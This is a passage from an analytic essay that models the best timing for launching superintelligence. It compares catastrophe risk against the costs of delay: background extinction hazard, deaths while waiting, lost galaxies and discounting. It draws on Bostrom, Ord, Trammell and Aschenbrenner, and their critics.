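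Each year of delay would lose about one part in 5 billion of the galaxies we could reach. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of them, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain within reach. These proportions are much the same for spacecraft travelling at any speed from 2% of the speed of light upwards.

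Ord thinks the share of reachable galaxies lost to delay matters more than the absolute number for most purposes. A year's delay would be worth it if it improved the chance of ever setting out, or what people achieved in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion. On his figures, a 10-million-year delay loses 0.2% of the galaxies and also uses up 1% of a billion-year future. If we include the galaxies, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of a little over eight million years, down from 10 million.

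These numbers depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating, and Ord notes some evidence against that model. There may also be less to lose than the number of galaxies suggests. Bostrom limited his estimate to one supercluster partly because, in a larger region, other civilisations are more likely to have settled somewhere before we could arrive. But even if the yearly loss were a thousand times greater than one in 5 billion, a tiny reduction in extinction risk would make up for a slowdown of a few years.

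### Dying of something else while waiting

A much larger cost is the danger of extinction from other causes during the wait, which came to about 0.2% in the example of the delayed cure. Let h be the hazard from all these causes together, and suppose that a successful launch would end this danger, for instance by providing reliable defences against pandemics. Let p(t) be the catastrophe risk if the launch takes place after t years. Safety research makes p(t) fall over time. The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

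e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

Here e^(−ht) is the continuous version of the earlier (1 − h)^D, with t as the length of the delay. To find the best launch date, we take the derivative with respect to t:

e^(−ht) × [−p′ − h(1 − p)]

where p′ is the yearly change in p, a negative number while the risk is falling. The derivative is positive, so that waiting helps, as long as −p′/(1 − p) is greater than h. In other words, humanity should wait while another year raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger fraction than the fraction h that it takes off the chance of getting there at all.

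Suppose p starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, while h is 0.1% a year. The table shows how waiting affects survival.

| Years of waiting | Catastrophe risk at launch | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 99.8% | 91.7% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 99.0% | 95.6% |
| 22.4 | 0.9% | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| 50 | 0.05% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
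| 100 | Almost zero | 90.5% | 90.5% |

The best wait is about 22 years, by which time p has fallen to about 0.9%. Waiting a century is hardly better than launching at once, because the other dangers during that time cancel nearly all the benefit of a safer launch. The expected loss each year from a 0.1% annual hazard is a million times the loss of one year from a billion-year future, and five million times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. On the impersonal view, the main reason to hurry is therefore the danger during the wait.

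The best wait depends heavily on h, and nobody has a good estimate of it. Natural causes contribute very little to it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) that the natural hazard is below one in 870,000 a year. The estimate draws on the record of large natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species have survived. If natural causes were the only danger, the best wait in the example would be about 87 years. With a hazard of 1% a year, it would be about 16 months, and humanity should accept a launch risk of 8.7%. Almost all the reason to hurry therefore comes from dangers that people create, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, and these are a reason to hurry only to the extent that advanced AI would protect us from them. If it would not, they would threaten humanity just as much after the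 launch, and hurrying would not improve our chances of survival.

A long wait does the most good when safety research makes steady progress over decades. If p halves every year, the best wait is only about six years, because little risk remains after that. If p falls by a hundredth each year, the best wait is about ten years, and it raises humanity's chances by only 0.05 percentage points.

If p stopped falling, the rule would favour launching immediately, even with a 50% chance of catastrophe. A constant hazard will eventually kill everyone who waits, while launching offers some chance of permanent safety. The argument's weak point is its assumption that only AI can end the background danger. If people could reduce that danger in other ways, such as arms control or better vaccines, they would have a good reason to keep waiting even after progress on AI safety had stalled.

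The calculation also treats humanity as a single decision-maker. By the same rule, a government that cared mainly about its own survival and saw a 1% yearly chance of losing a war without AI would do best to launch once the risk fell to 8.7%, long before it reached the 0.9% that is best for humanity in the example. A new safety technique that cut p from 10% to 5% might do harm, because this government would launch at once.

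### Does faster progress shorten the dangerous period?

So far we have assumed that h is constant, but it may depend on how advanced our technology is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a world that passes through dangerous levels of technology on the way to safer ones. If the world moves faster, it spends less time at each level. If a stage has a hazard of 0.1% a year and takes 100 years to get through, the chance of extinction during that stage is 9.5%. At twice the speed, the stage takes 50 years and the chance is 4.9%. The faster world may look more dangerous for a while, because it reaches the riskiest technologies sooner, but its total risk is lower.

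This holds only if the world eventually becomes safe. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at either speed. A world that stopped developing forever at a dangerous level would also eventually die out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a shock that returned the world to its state in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than it is now, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

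They also offer a reason to expect safety to arrive. As people get richer, a little extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to give up more for safety. The hazard then rises at first and later falls, as some economists believe pollution does when countries develop. This is enough for long-term survival only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

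In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% today, peaks around 25 years from now, and leaves humanity with a 65% chance of long-term survival. Moving all technology ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, holding all technology at today's level for two years would lower it by about 0.13 percentage points. A two-year slowdown that affected every technology would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than that to improve the chance of survival. This threshold is still low, but hundreds of thousands of times higher than the two in a billion from Bostrom's arithmetic.

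The model fits AI less well, because much of AI's danger may come from launching it rather than from living in a world that has it. Suppose each new technology carries a set chance of catastrophe when it is launched. Launching it sooner then doesn't change the total risk, though never launching it would lower the risk. More generally, if doubling the speed of progress doubles the yearly hazard, the total risk stays the same because the dangerous period is half as long. If it more than doubles the hazard, the total risk rises. That seems plausible for AI, because a developer in a hurry has less time to learn from one model before building the next. Amodei's argument for pacing relies on this kind of learning.

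Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe a case in which acceleration is disastrous. Dangerous technology develops faster, but safety measures improve on the same schedule as before. Survival is possible at the original pace, but at a faster one the danger grows too quickly for the safety measures to contain it, and catastrophe becomes certain. Supporters of an AI slowdown fear something close to this. They argue that alignment research and legislation take a certain amount of time, and that faster AI progress does not speed them up enough.

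Their more favourable results about policy also assume that governments make the best possible trade-off between safety and consumption. They acknowledge that real policy may be far from this, and cite Shulman and Thornley (2024), who argue that it is. The model therefore gives a good reason not to slow technology as a whole, but only a weak reason not to slow frontier AI. The paper accepts measures to reduce risk if these are "sufficiently targeted" and do little to slow general progress.

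### How long a future is at stake?

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years assumes a future lasting a billion years. Humanity can expect a future that long only if the danger falls almost to zero after AI arrives. If a constant hazard remains, the expected length of the future is one divided by that hazard. The table applies Bostrom's formula, D = Δp × T, to futures of different lengths.

| Yearly hazard after a successful launch | Expected length of the future | Delay worth one percentage point of risk | Risk reduction that justifies a two-year slowdown |
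|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion years | 10 million years | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 10,000 years | 2 in a million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10 years | 0.2 percentage points |
| 1% | 100 years | 1 year | 2 percentage points |

The philosopher David Thorstad has pressed this objection, which is awkward for people who think that humanity faces many serious dangers and conclude that preventing one of them is enormously valuable. If the other dangers persist, preventing one saves only the short future that the others would allow. To keep their conclusion, these people have to believe that we live in a temporary "time of perils", after which the hazard will fall to a very low level and stay there. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Thorstad thinks people have mostly asserted this without strong arguments.

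Their own model is one answer, since it explains why richer societies would spend more on safety. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft, and they believe the current version addresses his criticism. But they show only that the hazard would fall under good policy, not that societies like ours will adopt it.

Another answer is that people will spread out. A disaster on one planet would not kill people on another, so a civilisation with many independent settlements should be much harder to destroy. Ord makes this point but adds that wars and destructive ideologies could spread between settlements that remain in contact. They would not be fully independent until cosmic expansion had isolated them, many billions of years from now.

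Advanced AI might end the time of perils, by detecting new diseases early or keeping the peace. That would justify assuming a long future in Bostrom's formula. But anyone who expects AI to remove most other dangers also has to include those dangers in h, which strengthens the case for an earlier launch.

We could also average over the possible lengths of the future. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the future lasts a billion years, and otherwise it lasts about 1,000. The expected length is then about a million years, so avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk is worth 10,000 years of delay. This reply is mathematically sound, but the result depends almost entirely on a small probability for which there is little evidence. If the chance of a billion-year future were one in a billion, the expected length would be barely more than 1,000 years.

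Suppose none of these answers works, and a hazard of 0.1% a year will last forever. A two-year slowdown then has to lower the catastrophe risk p by about 0.2 percentage points to break even. If p starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the slowdown lowers it by 1.9 points, nearly ten times the required amount. If p falls by only a hundredth of its value each year, the slowdown lowers it by about 0.2 points and roughly breaks even.

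## What changes if only people alive today count?

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If only they count, one percentage point of extinction risk means 82 million expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide from all causes in 1.3 years. If advanced AI would prevent every death, a one-year delay leads to 62 million deaths, so it has to lower extinction risk by about 0.76 percentage points to break even. A two-year delay has to lower it by 1.5 points, whereas on the impersonal view, with a billion-year future at stake, a reduction of two in a billion was enough to justify the same delay.

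If AI would prevent only 40% of deaths, the reduction in risk needed to justify each year of delay falls to 0.3 percentage points. It falls further, to less than 0.1 points, if we count years of life instead of deaths. Someone who dies waiting for a treatment that would have added ten years loses only those ten years, whereas a catastrophe would take about 40 years from the average person. But if AI could stop ageing, people who died waiting would lose centuries, just like those killed in a catastrophe, so counting deaths would again give about the right answer. On the person-affecting view, then, the case for speed depends mostly on how much longer AI would let people live.

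### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom assumes that people could live much longer. In his 2026 paper, he objects to writers who compare launching superintelligence to Russian roulette, a game that is safe for anyone who refuses to play. He compares it instead to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient runs a small risk every day, which adds up. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. He might also do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

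Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". This is true, but without superintelligence people die one at a time and leave children behind. The comparison works only if we ignore that difference, as the strict person-affecting view does.

Bostrom's first model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant hazard, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch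 kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. More generally, let m₀ be the yearly hazard of death before the launch and m₁ the hazard after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. The condition is then

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The table gives the highest tolerable risk for two life expectancies and three levels of quality.

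| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

By this standard, a one-in-three chance of AI killing everyone would be worth taking even if AI added only 20 years to the average life. The acceptable risk is so high partly because the alternative in the model is to go without superintelligence forever, which few people in the debate want. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a ban of unlimited duration, seem to want superintelligence eventually. The model is therefore of little use in judging a slowdown of a few years.

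### How long should the patient wait?

His second model lets the launch happen at any time t. The catastrophe risk starts at p₀ and falls by a constant fraction g each year as safety research progresses, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt), with r = −ln(1 − g). The remaining life expectancy of people alive today is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch date:

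t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. We can also read the formula as a threshold: humanity should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, r is 0.105. With Bostrom's figures, m₀ is 1/40, or 0.025, and m₁ is 1/1,400, or 0.0007. The threshold p* is then 18.6%. The best wait is about eight months, the time the risk takes to fall from 20% to that threshold.

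The next table applies the same formula to other cases, most of which Bostrom also lists.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
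| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model on LessWrong spotted the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

As on the impersonal view, very fast safety research shortens the best wait, and so does very slow research unless the risk is extreme. Only a high starting risk combined with fairly slow progress justifies a wait of more than ten years. In the model, at a 10% rate of progress, launching at the best time still carries nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

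With the same rate of progress and a starting risk of 10%, the best wait on the impersonal view was about 22 years, whereas launching immediately is best in Bostrom's model. The reason to hurry in the impersonal calculation was a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, while here it is ordinary death, which has a yearly risk 25 times as high.

Launching somewhat earlier or later than the best date makes little difference to life expectancy. In the 20% example, life expectancy is 1,120 years with an immediate launch, 1,121 with an eight-month wait, and 1,118 with a two-year wait. Compared with an immediate launch, the two-year wait would cut the catastrophe risk from 20% to 16.2% and shorten the average person's expected lifespan by about 0.2%. So even on Bostrom's assumptions, the person-affecting view gives hardly any reason to object to the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants,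 provided that the time lowers the risk this quickly.

### Does the model exaggerate the cost of waiting?

A 2.5% chance of dying each year would mean 205 million deaths a year, or about 560,000 a day. Bostrom puts the real number at 170,000 a day in his introduction. The model's rate is more than three times too high because the model assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying every year, and that constant chance must be 2.5% for people to have 40 years left on average. In reality, the chance is low for most people now and rises steeply as they age, so the average person can have 40 years left even though only 0.76% of the population dies this year.

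This does no harm when the choice is between launching now and never launching, since only the average matters there, but it matters a great deal for a short delay, because the people who lose out are those who die during the delay. With m₀ at 0.76%, the threshold in the example falls from about 19% to about 6%, which makes a launch at 20% risk much too early.

We can't calculate the longer wait by using 0.76% for the whole period, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. But the threshold formula still works if m₀ is the death rate among today's people in the year of the launch. If that rate has risen to 1% by then, the threshold is 8%. Replacing one unrealistic input therefore lengthens the wait from eight months to nearly nine years, when the risk reaches that threshold. From a starting risk of 10%, the best wait becomes a few years instead of none.

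One of Bostrom's readers worried that if the model recommends a three-year wait today, running it again next year for everyone alive then would produce another three-year wait, and so on forever. It wouldn't, because the risk will have fallen in the meantime and will be closer to the threshold. But recalculating can still lengthen the delay, because each new calculation would include children born since the last one, who have low death rates. If births kept the population's death rate at 0.76%, a government that recalculated every year would wait until the risk fell to 6% and launch after about 11 years instead of nine, which would give the people who first agreed to the plan reason to feel cheated.

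The figure of 1,400 years has little effect on the results. Another reader called it arbitrary and claimed that with a million years, an immediate launch would nearly always be best in the model. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, but replied that in his fuller models waiting is still best in many cases even if people would live for a billion years. In the simple model, a million-year lifespan raises the threshold in the example only from 18.6% to 19.2%, and the best wait is still about five months. Once the possible gain in lifespan is large, increasing it further affects the value of launching now and launching later almost equally, so the choice depends on the chance of living to receive it.

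A much smaller gain in years of life does change the result. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would be about 6%, even with Bostrom's high death rate. Slow medical progress after the launch matters much less. If treatments took ten years to have any effect, the threshold would be 18.5%.

### Hurry first and pause later

So far safety research has progressed at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once developers had a system ready to launch, since they could study that system and use it to help with the research. He therefore divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until the system, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), exists. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. He assumes that safety research in Phase 2 would advance very rapidly for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, at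 roughly its earlier pace for several years, and very slowly after that.

For a wide range of starting risks, the best policy in this model is to pause for months or a few years at the start of Phase 2. If decision-makers can also change the length of Phase 1, it is better to shorten it in many of the scenarios. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". These results assume some discounting of later years and diminishing returns to a longer life, but a simple example without either explains the pattern.

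Suppose the risk is 10%, so that launching now gives a life expectancy of 1,260 years. If research before AGI exists lowers the risk by a tenth each year, a one-year delay at that stage cuts the risk to 9% but reduces life expectancy by about 16 years. If a one-year pause after AGI exists lets research halve the risk to 5%, life expectancy rises by 38 years. Whether a year of waiting helps can therefore depend on whether AGI already exists.

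With the corrected death rate, the advice to pause late still holds, but the advice to hurry beforehand is less secure. If 0.76% of people die each year, the early delay raises life expectancy by about five years instead of reducing it, so saving that year by speeding up Phase 1 is no longer an obvious gain. The late pause raises life expectancy by about 61 years, so someone who could have only one of the two should choose the late pause. Hurrying would then need another justification, such as the danger that people tire of an early pause and refuse a later one, which is one of the many ways Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire.

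Bostrom also considers what happens if developers can test the system during the pause. At first they consider seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. They run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In most of his cases, the average delay is short. The tests he imagines are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. Better tests would make a pause more valuable, but only if the people in charge were willing to act on a bad result.

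### Who should want an early launch?

The threshold formula gives very different results for different people, which an average hides. If the risk again falls by a tenth each year, a healthy 40-year-old with a 0.2% chance of dying this year should want to wait until it is down to about 1%. A frail person with a yearly hazard of 10% should accept a launch at 48%. No single launch date would suit them both if each cares only about their own lifespan.

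Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier date. Those close to death may die before the odds improve, and those whose lives are bad have less to lose and more to gain. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as prioritarians do, also makes the best date for society earlier.

Bostrom says that people in poor countries have fewer years of life left, on average, than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows this gap but does not close it. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest nations can exceed 25 years.

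Giving priority to the worst off could favour an earlier or a later launch, depending on who counts as worst off in length of life. If they are people with few years left, or people whose whole lives will be short, Bostrom expects this priority to favour an earlier launch in most cases. On the "full cup" view, a life of about seventy years is full, and living much longer adds little. The young would then have the stronger claim, because they could still miss out on a normal lifespan and a risky launch threatens them most. This would make the best launch date significantly later.

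Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that seventy years seem enough only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives more than others assume, but we can't learn from it whether they would value a tenth century as much as another year with their families.

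For an early launch to help the poor, they would also have to receive the treatments. One of Bostrom's readers pointed out that his calculations assume everyone gets the longer life, though perhaps only billionaires would. If 3,000 people lived for 1,400 years and everyone else's lifespan stayed the same, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. If one person in a hundred got the treatment, the highest tolerable risk in the launch-or-never model would fall from 97% to 25%, and the threshold in the 20% example would fall from 18.6% to about 5%. Bostrom leaves most questions about who would benefit outside the paper, but without answers we can't tell whether an early launch would help the poor or only expose them to the risk.

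### Would people accept the bargain?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader used this to imagine an offer to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is slightly better than 40. In the launch-or-never model, this offer is equivalent to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, but nearly everyone would find the offer horrifying. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the launch is worse, since under the offer the surviving 3% could have children.

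Bostrom replied that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on his model. The model shows only that life expectancy goes up, and it leaves out many things that matter. He added that killing people might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand.

His first point is fair, and under his later models it is better to wait in many cases where the first would favor launching. But the reader's objection also applies to the timing model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its value each year, the best time to launch under that model is when there is still a 32% chance of killing everyone. The point about inequality doesn't help much either, because it implies that a catastrophe is less bad if it leaves no survivors. If the bargain seems wrong, the most likely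 reasons are that a few people's extra centuries don't make up for the early deaths of many, and that we care whether anyone is left.

The dispute centres on the second reason. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called it "deeply sociopathic" to decide for society as if humanity's survival had no value beyond the lives of people now living. He said that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality.

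Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view may deserve some weight among other views, but that he does not endorse it as the whole truth. He thinks working out what each view implies is useful, and he had already written several papers from the impersonal perspective. In response to the concern about children, he pointed out that people also love their parents and grandparents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, so the two concerns might roughly cancel out.

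That may be right for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover grandchildren not yet born or the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom concedes that he set the latter aside for a separate analysis. Another reader tested how much it matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the 20% example, this lengthens the delay before launch from eight months to 11 years, by which time the catastrophe risk has fallen to about 6%. People alive today can still expect to live about 1,008 years. None of the cases in Bostrom's table still calls for an immediate launch, and every delay grows by at least four years.

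The test shows that the recommendation to hurry is fragile. Because waiting does so little harm near the best date, even a modest concern for humanity's future justifies a much longer delay. The test doesn't prove that people would make this sacrifice, and the sacrifice would be pointless where safety research makes no progress.

Bostrom and Habryka disagreed about how much people care about future generations. Bostrom claimed that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might exist in future millennia. A reader who sided with him cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, which reports that, when asked in the simplest way, "participants do not find human extinction uniquely bad". The reader also mentioned falling birth rates and the slow response to climate change. Habryka replied to Bostrom that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and even longer for nuclear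 waste, and that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived out happy lives. Bostrom noted that governments spend little on such plans compared with services for current citizens.

The survey result is weaker evidence for Bostrom's side than it looks. People can think extinction is terrible without thinking it is uniquely bad, and they might answer differently if first asked to consider the generations that would never exist. Low birth rates reflect how many children people want, not whether they want humanity to survive. Since a sacrifice of 10% is enough to add a decade to the best wait, a useful survey would ask how much of a longer life people would give up to make extinction less likely.

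Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that ordinary people would want Bostrom's bargain. He expects they would think it mad to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He also points out that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. Unlike a heart patient, who can refuse an operation, most people would have no say in the launch of a superintelligence. He admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

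This is a serious gap in the surgery analogy. Bostrom answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by saying that one can study the trade-offs regardless of who makes the final decision, and that is true of the calculations. But a high average life expectancy doesn't entitle anyone to take the risk on other people's behalf. Requiring consent is also awkward for supporters of a slowdown, since a patient who dies waiting may not have agreed to wait. A majority vote would at least give a say to both those who object to the risk and those who object to the wait, though the old and the sick might well be outvoted.

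### Longer lives without superintelligence

Superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer, and any alternative makes waiting less harmful to people alive today. Bostrom imagines we learn that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when it would be far safer, because most people living now would still be alive to benefit. Their risk of dying over those 50 years would be about the same as over less than ten years today.

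One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though he models safety research in great detail. By a rough calculation, a one-in-five chance that people alive today would reach 1,400-year lifespans without superintelligence would raise their average life expectancy without a launch from 40 years to 312. The highest tolerable risk in the launch-or-never model would then fall from 97% to 78%. At even odds, it would fall to 49%.

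Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He saw this as another reason to pause late, when medical researchers would have more capable AI. Other readers suggested cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them, so they cannot do much to reduce the loss from a delay.

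But he accepted the principle behind these suggestions. If people could become safe both individually and collectively, he wrote, the person-affecting view would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace of AI development". Supporters of a slowdown who want to persuade someone with that view therefore have a reason to fund research on ageing as well as on AI safety, because longer lives would give people now alive more time to wait for a safer launch.

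## How do discounting and diminishing returns change the balance?

So far, a year of life has counted the same whenever someone lives it, and ten times as many years have usually counted as ten times as good. Many economists reject both assumptions. They discount later benefits and assume that the more people have of something good, the less a further unit adds. If the distant future counts for little, extinction looks less overwhelming, but the centuries of life that AI might bring also count for less.

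### Why people discount the future

One reason to discount is that people in the future will probably be richer, and an extra dollar does less good for someone who already has plenty. As Ord points out, this is a reason to discount money, but not happiness or life itself.

Another reason to discount future benefits is that the people who would receive them may not be alive by then. A 40-year-old might care less about a pension at 95 because she may not live to collect it, and humanity may die out before a distant benefit arrives. The earlier calculations already include the risks of death and extinction, so discounting for them would count them twice.

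Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit merely because it comes later. Someone with this preference would value a happy year in 2130 less than an equally happy year in 2030, even if both were certain.

The Ramsey formula, which goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, combines pure time preference with the effect of growing wealth:

discount rate for money = δ + γ × g

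Here δ is the yearly rate of pure time preference and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The curvature γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if γ is 2, it does a quarter as much.

With δ at 1%, γ at 2 and growth at 2%, the discount rate is 5%, so a dollar ten years from now is worth about 61 cents today. If AI raised growth to 10%, the rate would be 21% and the same dollar would be worth 12 cents, because each additional dollar matters less as AI raises incomes.

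*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024), a commentary on an economics paper of the same name, puts the discount rates that the American and British governments use at roughly 2 to 4%. These rates apply to money, so only part of them is pure time preference (δ). With growth of 2%, an official rate of 4% leaves 2% for δ if γ is 1, and nothing if γ is 2. Anyone who applies the full official rate to lives or happiness is therefore discounting them at least partly because future people will have more money.

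### How long a delay is worth it?

With pure time preference, even an endless future has a finite value. If each year is worth v and future years are discounted at a rate δ, all future years together are worth v/δ. That is about 33 times the value of one year when δ is 3%, and 1,000 times when it is 0.1%. A 3% rate has the same mathematical effect as a 3% yearly chance of extinction, which would give humanity an expected future of about 33 years. At that rate, one death today counts as much as about ten trillion deaths a thousand years from now.

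To see how this affects a slowdown, suppose a year is worth v now and v + b after a successful launch, where b includes everything AI improves, from health to income. Launching now with catastrophe risk p has an expected value of

(1 − p)(v + b)/δ

If the launch waits D years and the risk falls by Δp in the meantime, people first live D years at today's level and then take the smaller risk:

v(1 − e^(−δD))/δ + e^(−δD)(1 − p + Δp)(v + b)/δ

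Setting the two equal gives the longest delay worth accepting:

D* = (1/δ) × ln[1 + Δp(v + b) / ((1 − p)(v + b) − v)]

The table applies this to a cut of one percentage point from a starting risk of 10%.

| Value of a year after launch, compared with now | δ = 3% | δ = 1.5% | δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 4.7 years | 9.3 years | 140 years |
| 2 times | 10 months | 20 months | 25 years |
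| 10 times | 5 months | 10 months | 12 years |
| 100 times | 4.5 months | 9 months | 11 years |

On the impersonal view without discounting, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay if humanity's future would last a billion years. A discount rate (δ) of 3% a year reduces that to months. Once the improvement from launching is large, its exact size matters much less, because a better future increases both the loss from a catastrophe and the loss from waiting. If the improvement is small enough, launching isn't worth the risk. At a 10% risk, a year after launch would have to be at least 11% better than a year now to justify launching.

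Suppose life after launch would be twice as good, and the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, so a two-year slowdown would cut it to 8.1%. To be worthwhile, the slowdown has to cut the risk by 2.5 points if δ is 3%, but only by 1.2 points if δ is 1.5%. The actual cut is 1.9 points, which makes the slowdown worthwhile for anyone whose δ is below about 2.3%. Two people could therefore agree about the technology and the danger but disagree about Amodei's "extra year or two" because one is slightly less patient.

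Discounting also reduces the weight of deaths from a slowdown, since most of them happen years later. In the example where a two-year slowdown led to about 50 million deaths, a 3% discount rate would make them count as about 42 million if treatments took ten years to spread, and as 32 million if they took thirty. Discounting reduces the loss from extinction much more, because that loss extends much further into the future.

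### When impatience favours waiting

Bostrom finds in his 2026 paper that pure time preference can favour a later launch. If AI only makes life longer, the extra centuries are far away, so discounting reduces their value. Someone killed by a failed launch loses nearer years, which count almost in full.

At a 3% annual discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life today, and the 40 years people can expect without AI are worth about 18. Discounting therefore reduces the gain from 35-fold to less than twofold. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest tolerable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

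The tolerable risk is higher if AI also makes life much better, because the improvement starts at launch and an impatient person dislikes every year of waiting for it. If life after launch is twice as good, the highest tolerable risk at a 3% discount rate goes back up to 72%.

We can add discounting to the threshold from the previous section. As before, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch, q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The launch should happen once the risk has fallen to

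p* = [m₀ + δ − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + δ)] / (m₀ + δ + r)

This reproduces the waiting times Bostrom lists. If life is no better after launch, δ appears only in the denominator, so more impatience always lowers the threshold and lengthens the wait. If life is better, more impatience raises the threshold whenever

q₁/q₀ > 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r

With Bostrom's death rates and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, life after the launch has to be about 1.23 times as good as life before it for impatience to favour an earlier launch. If the risk falls by only a hundredth each year, it has to be 3.4 times as good.

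The table compares Bostrom's best waits. The last column also includes diminishing returns to a longer or better life.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk | No discounting | 3% | 3%, life twice as good | 3%, twice as good, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | 50% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
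| 1% | 80% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

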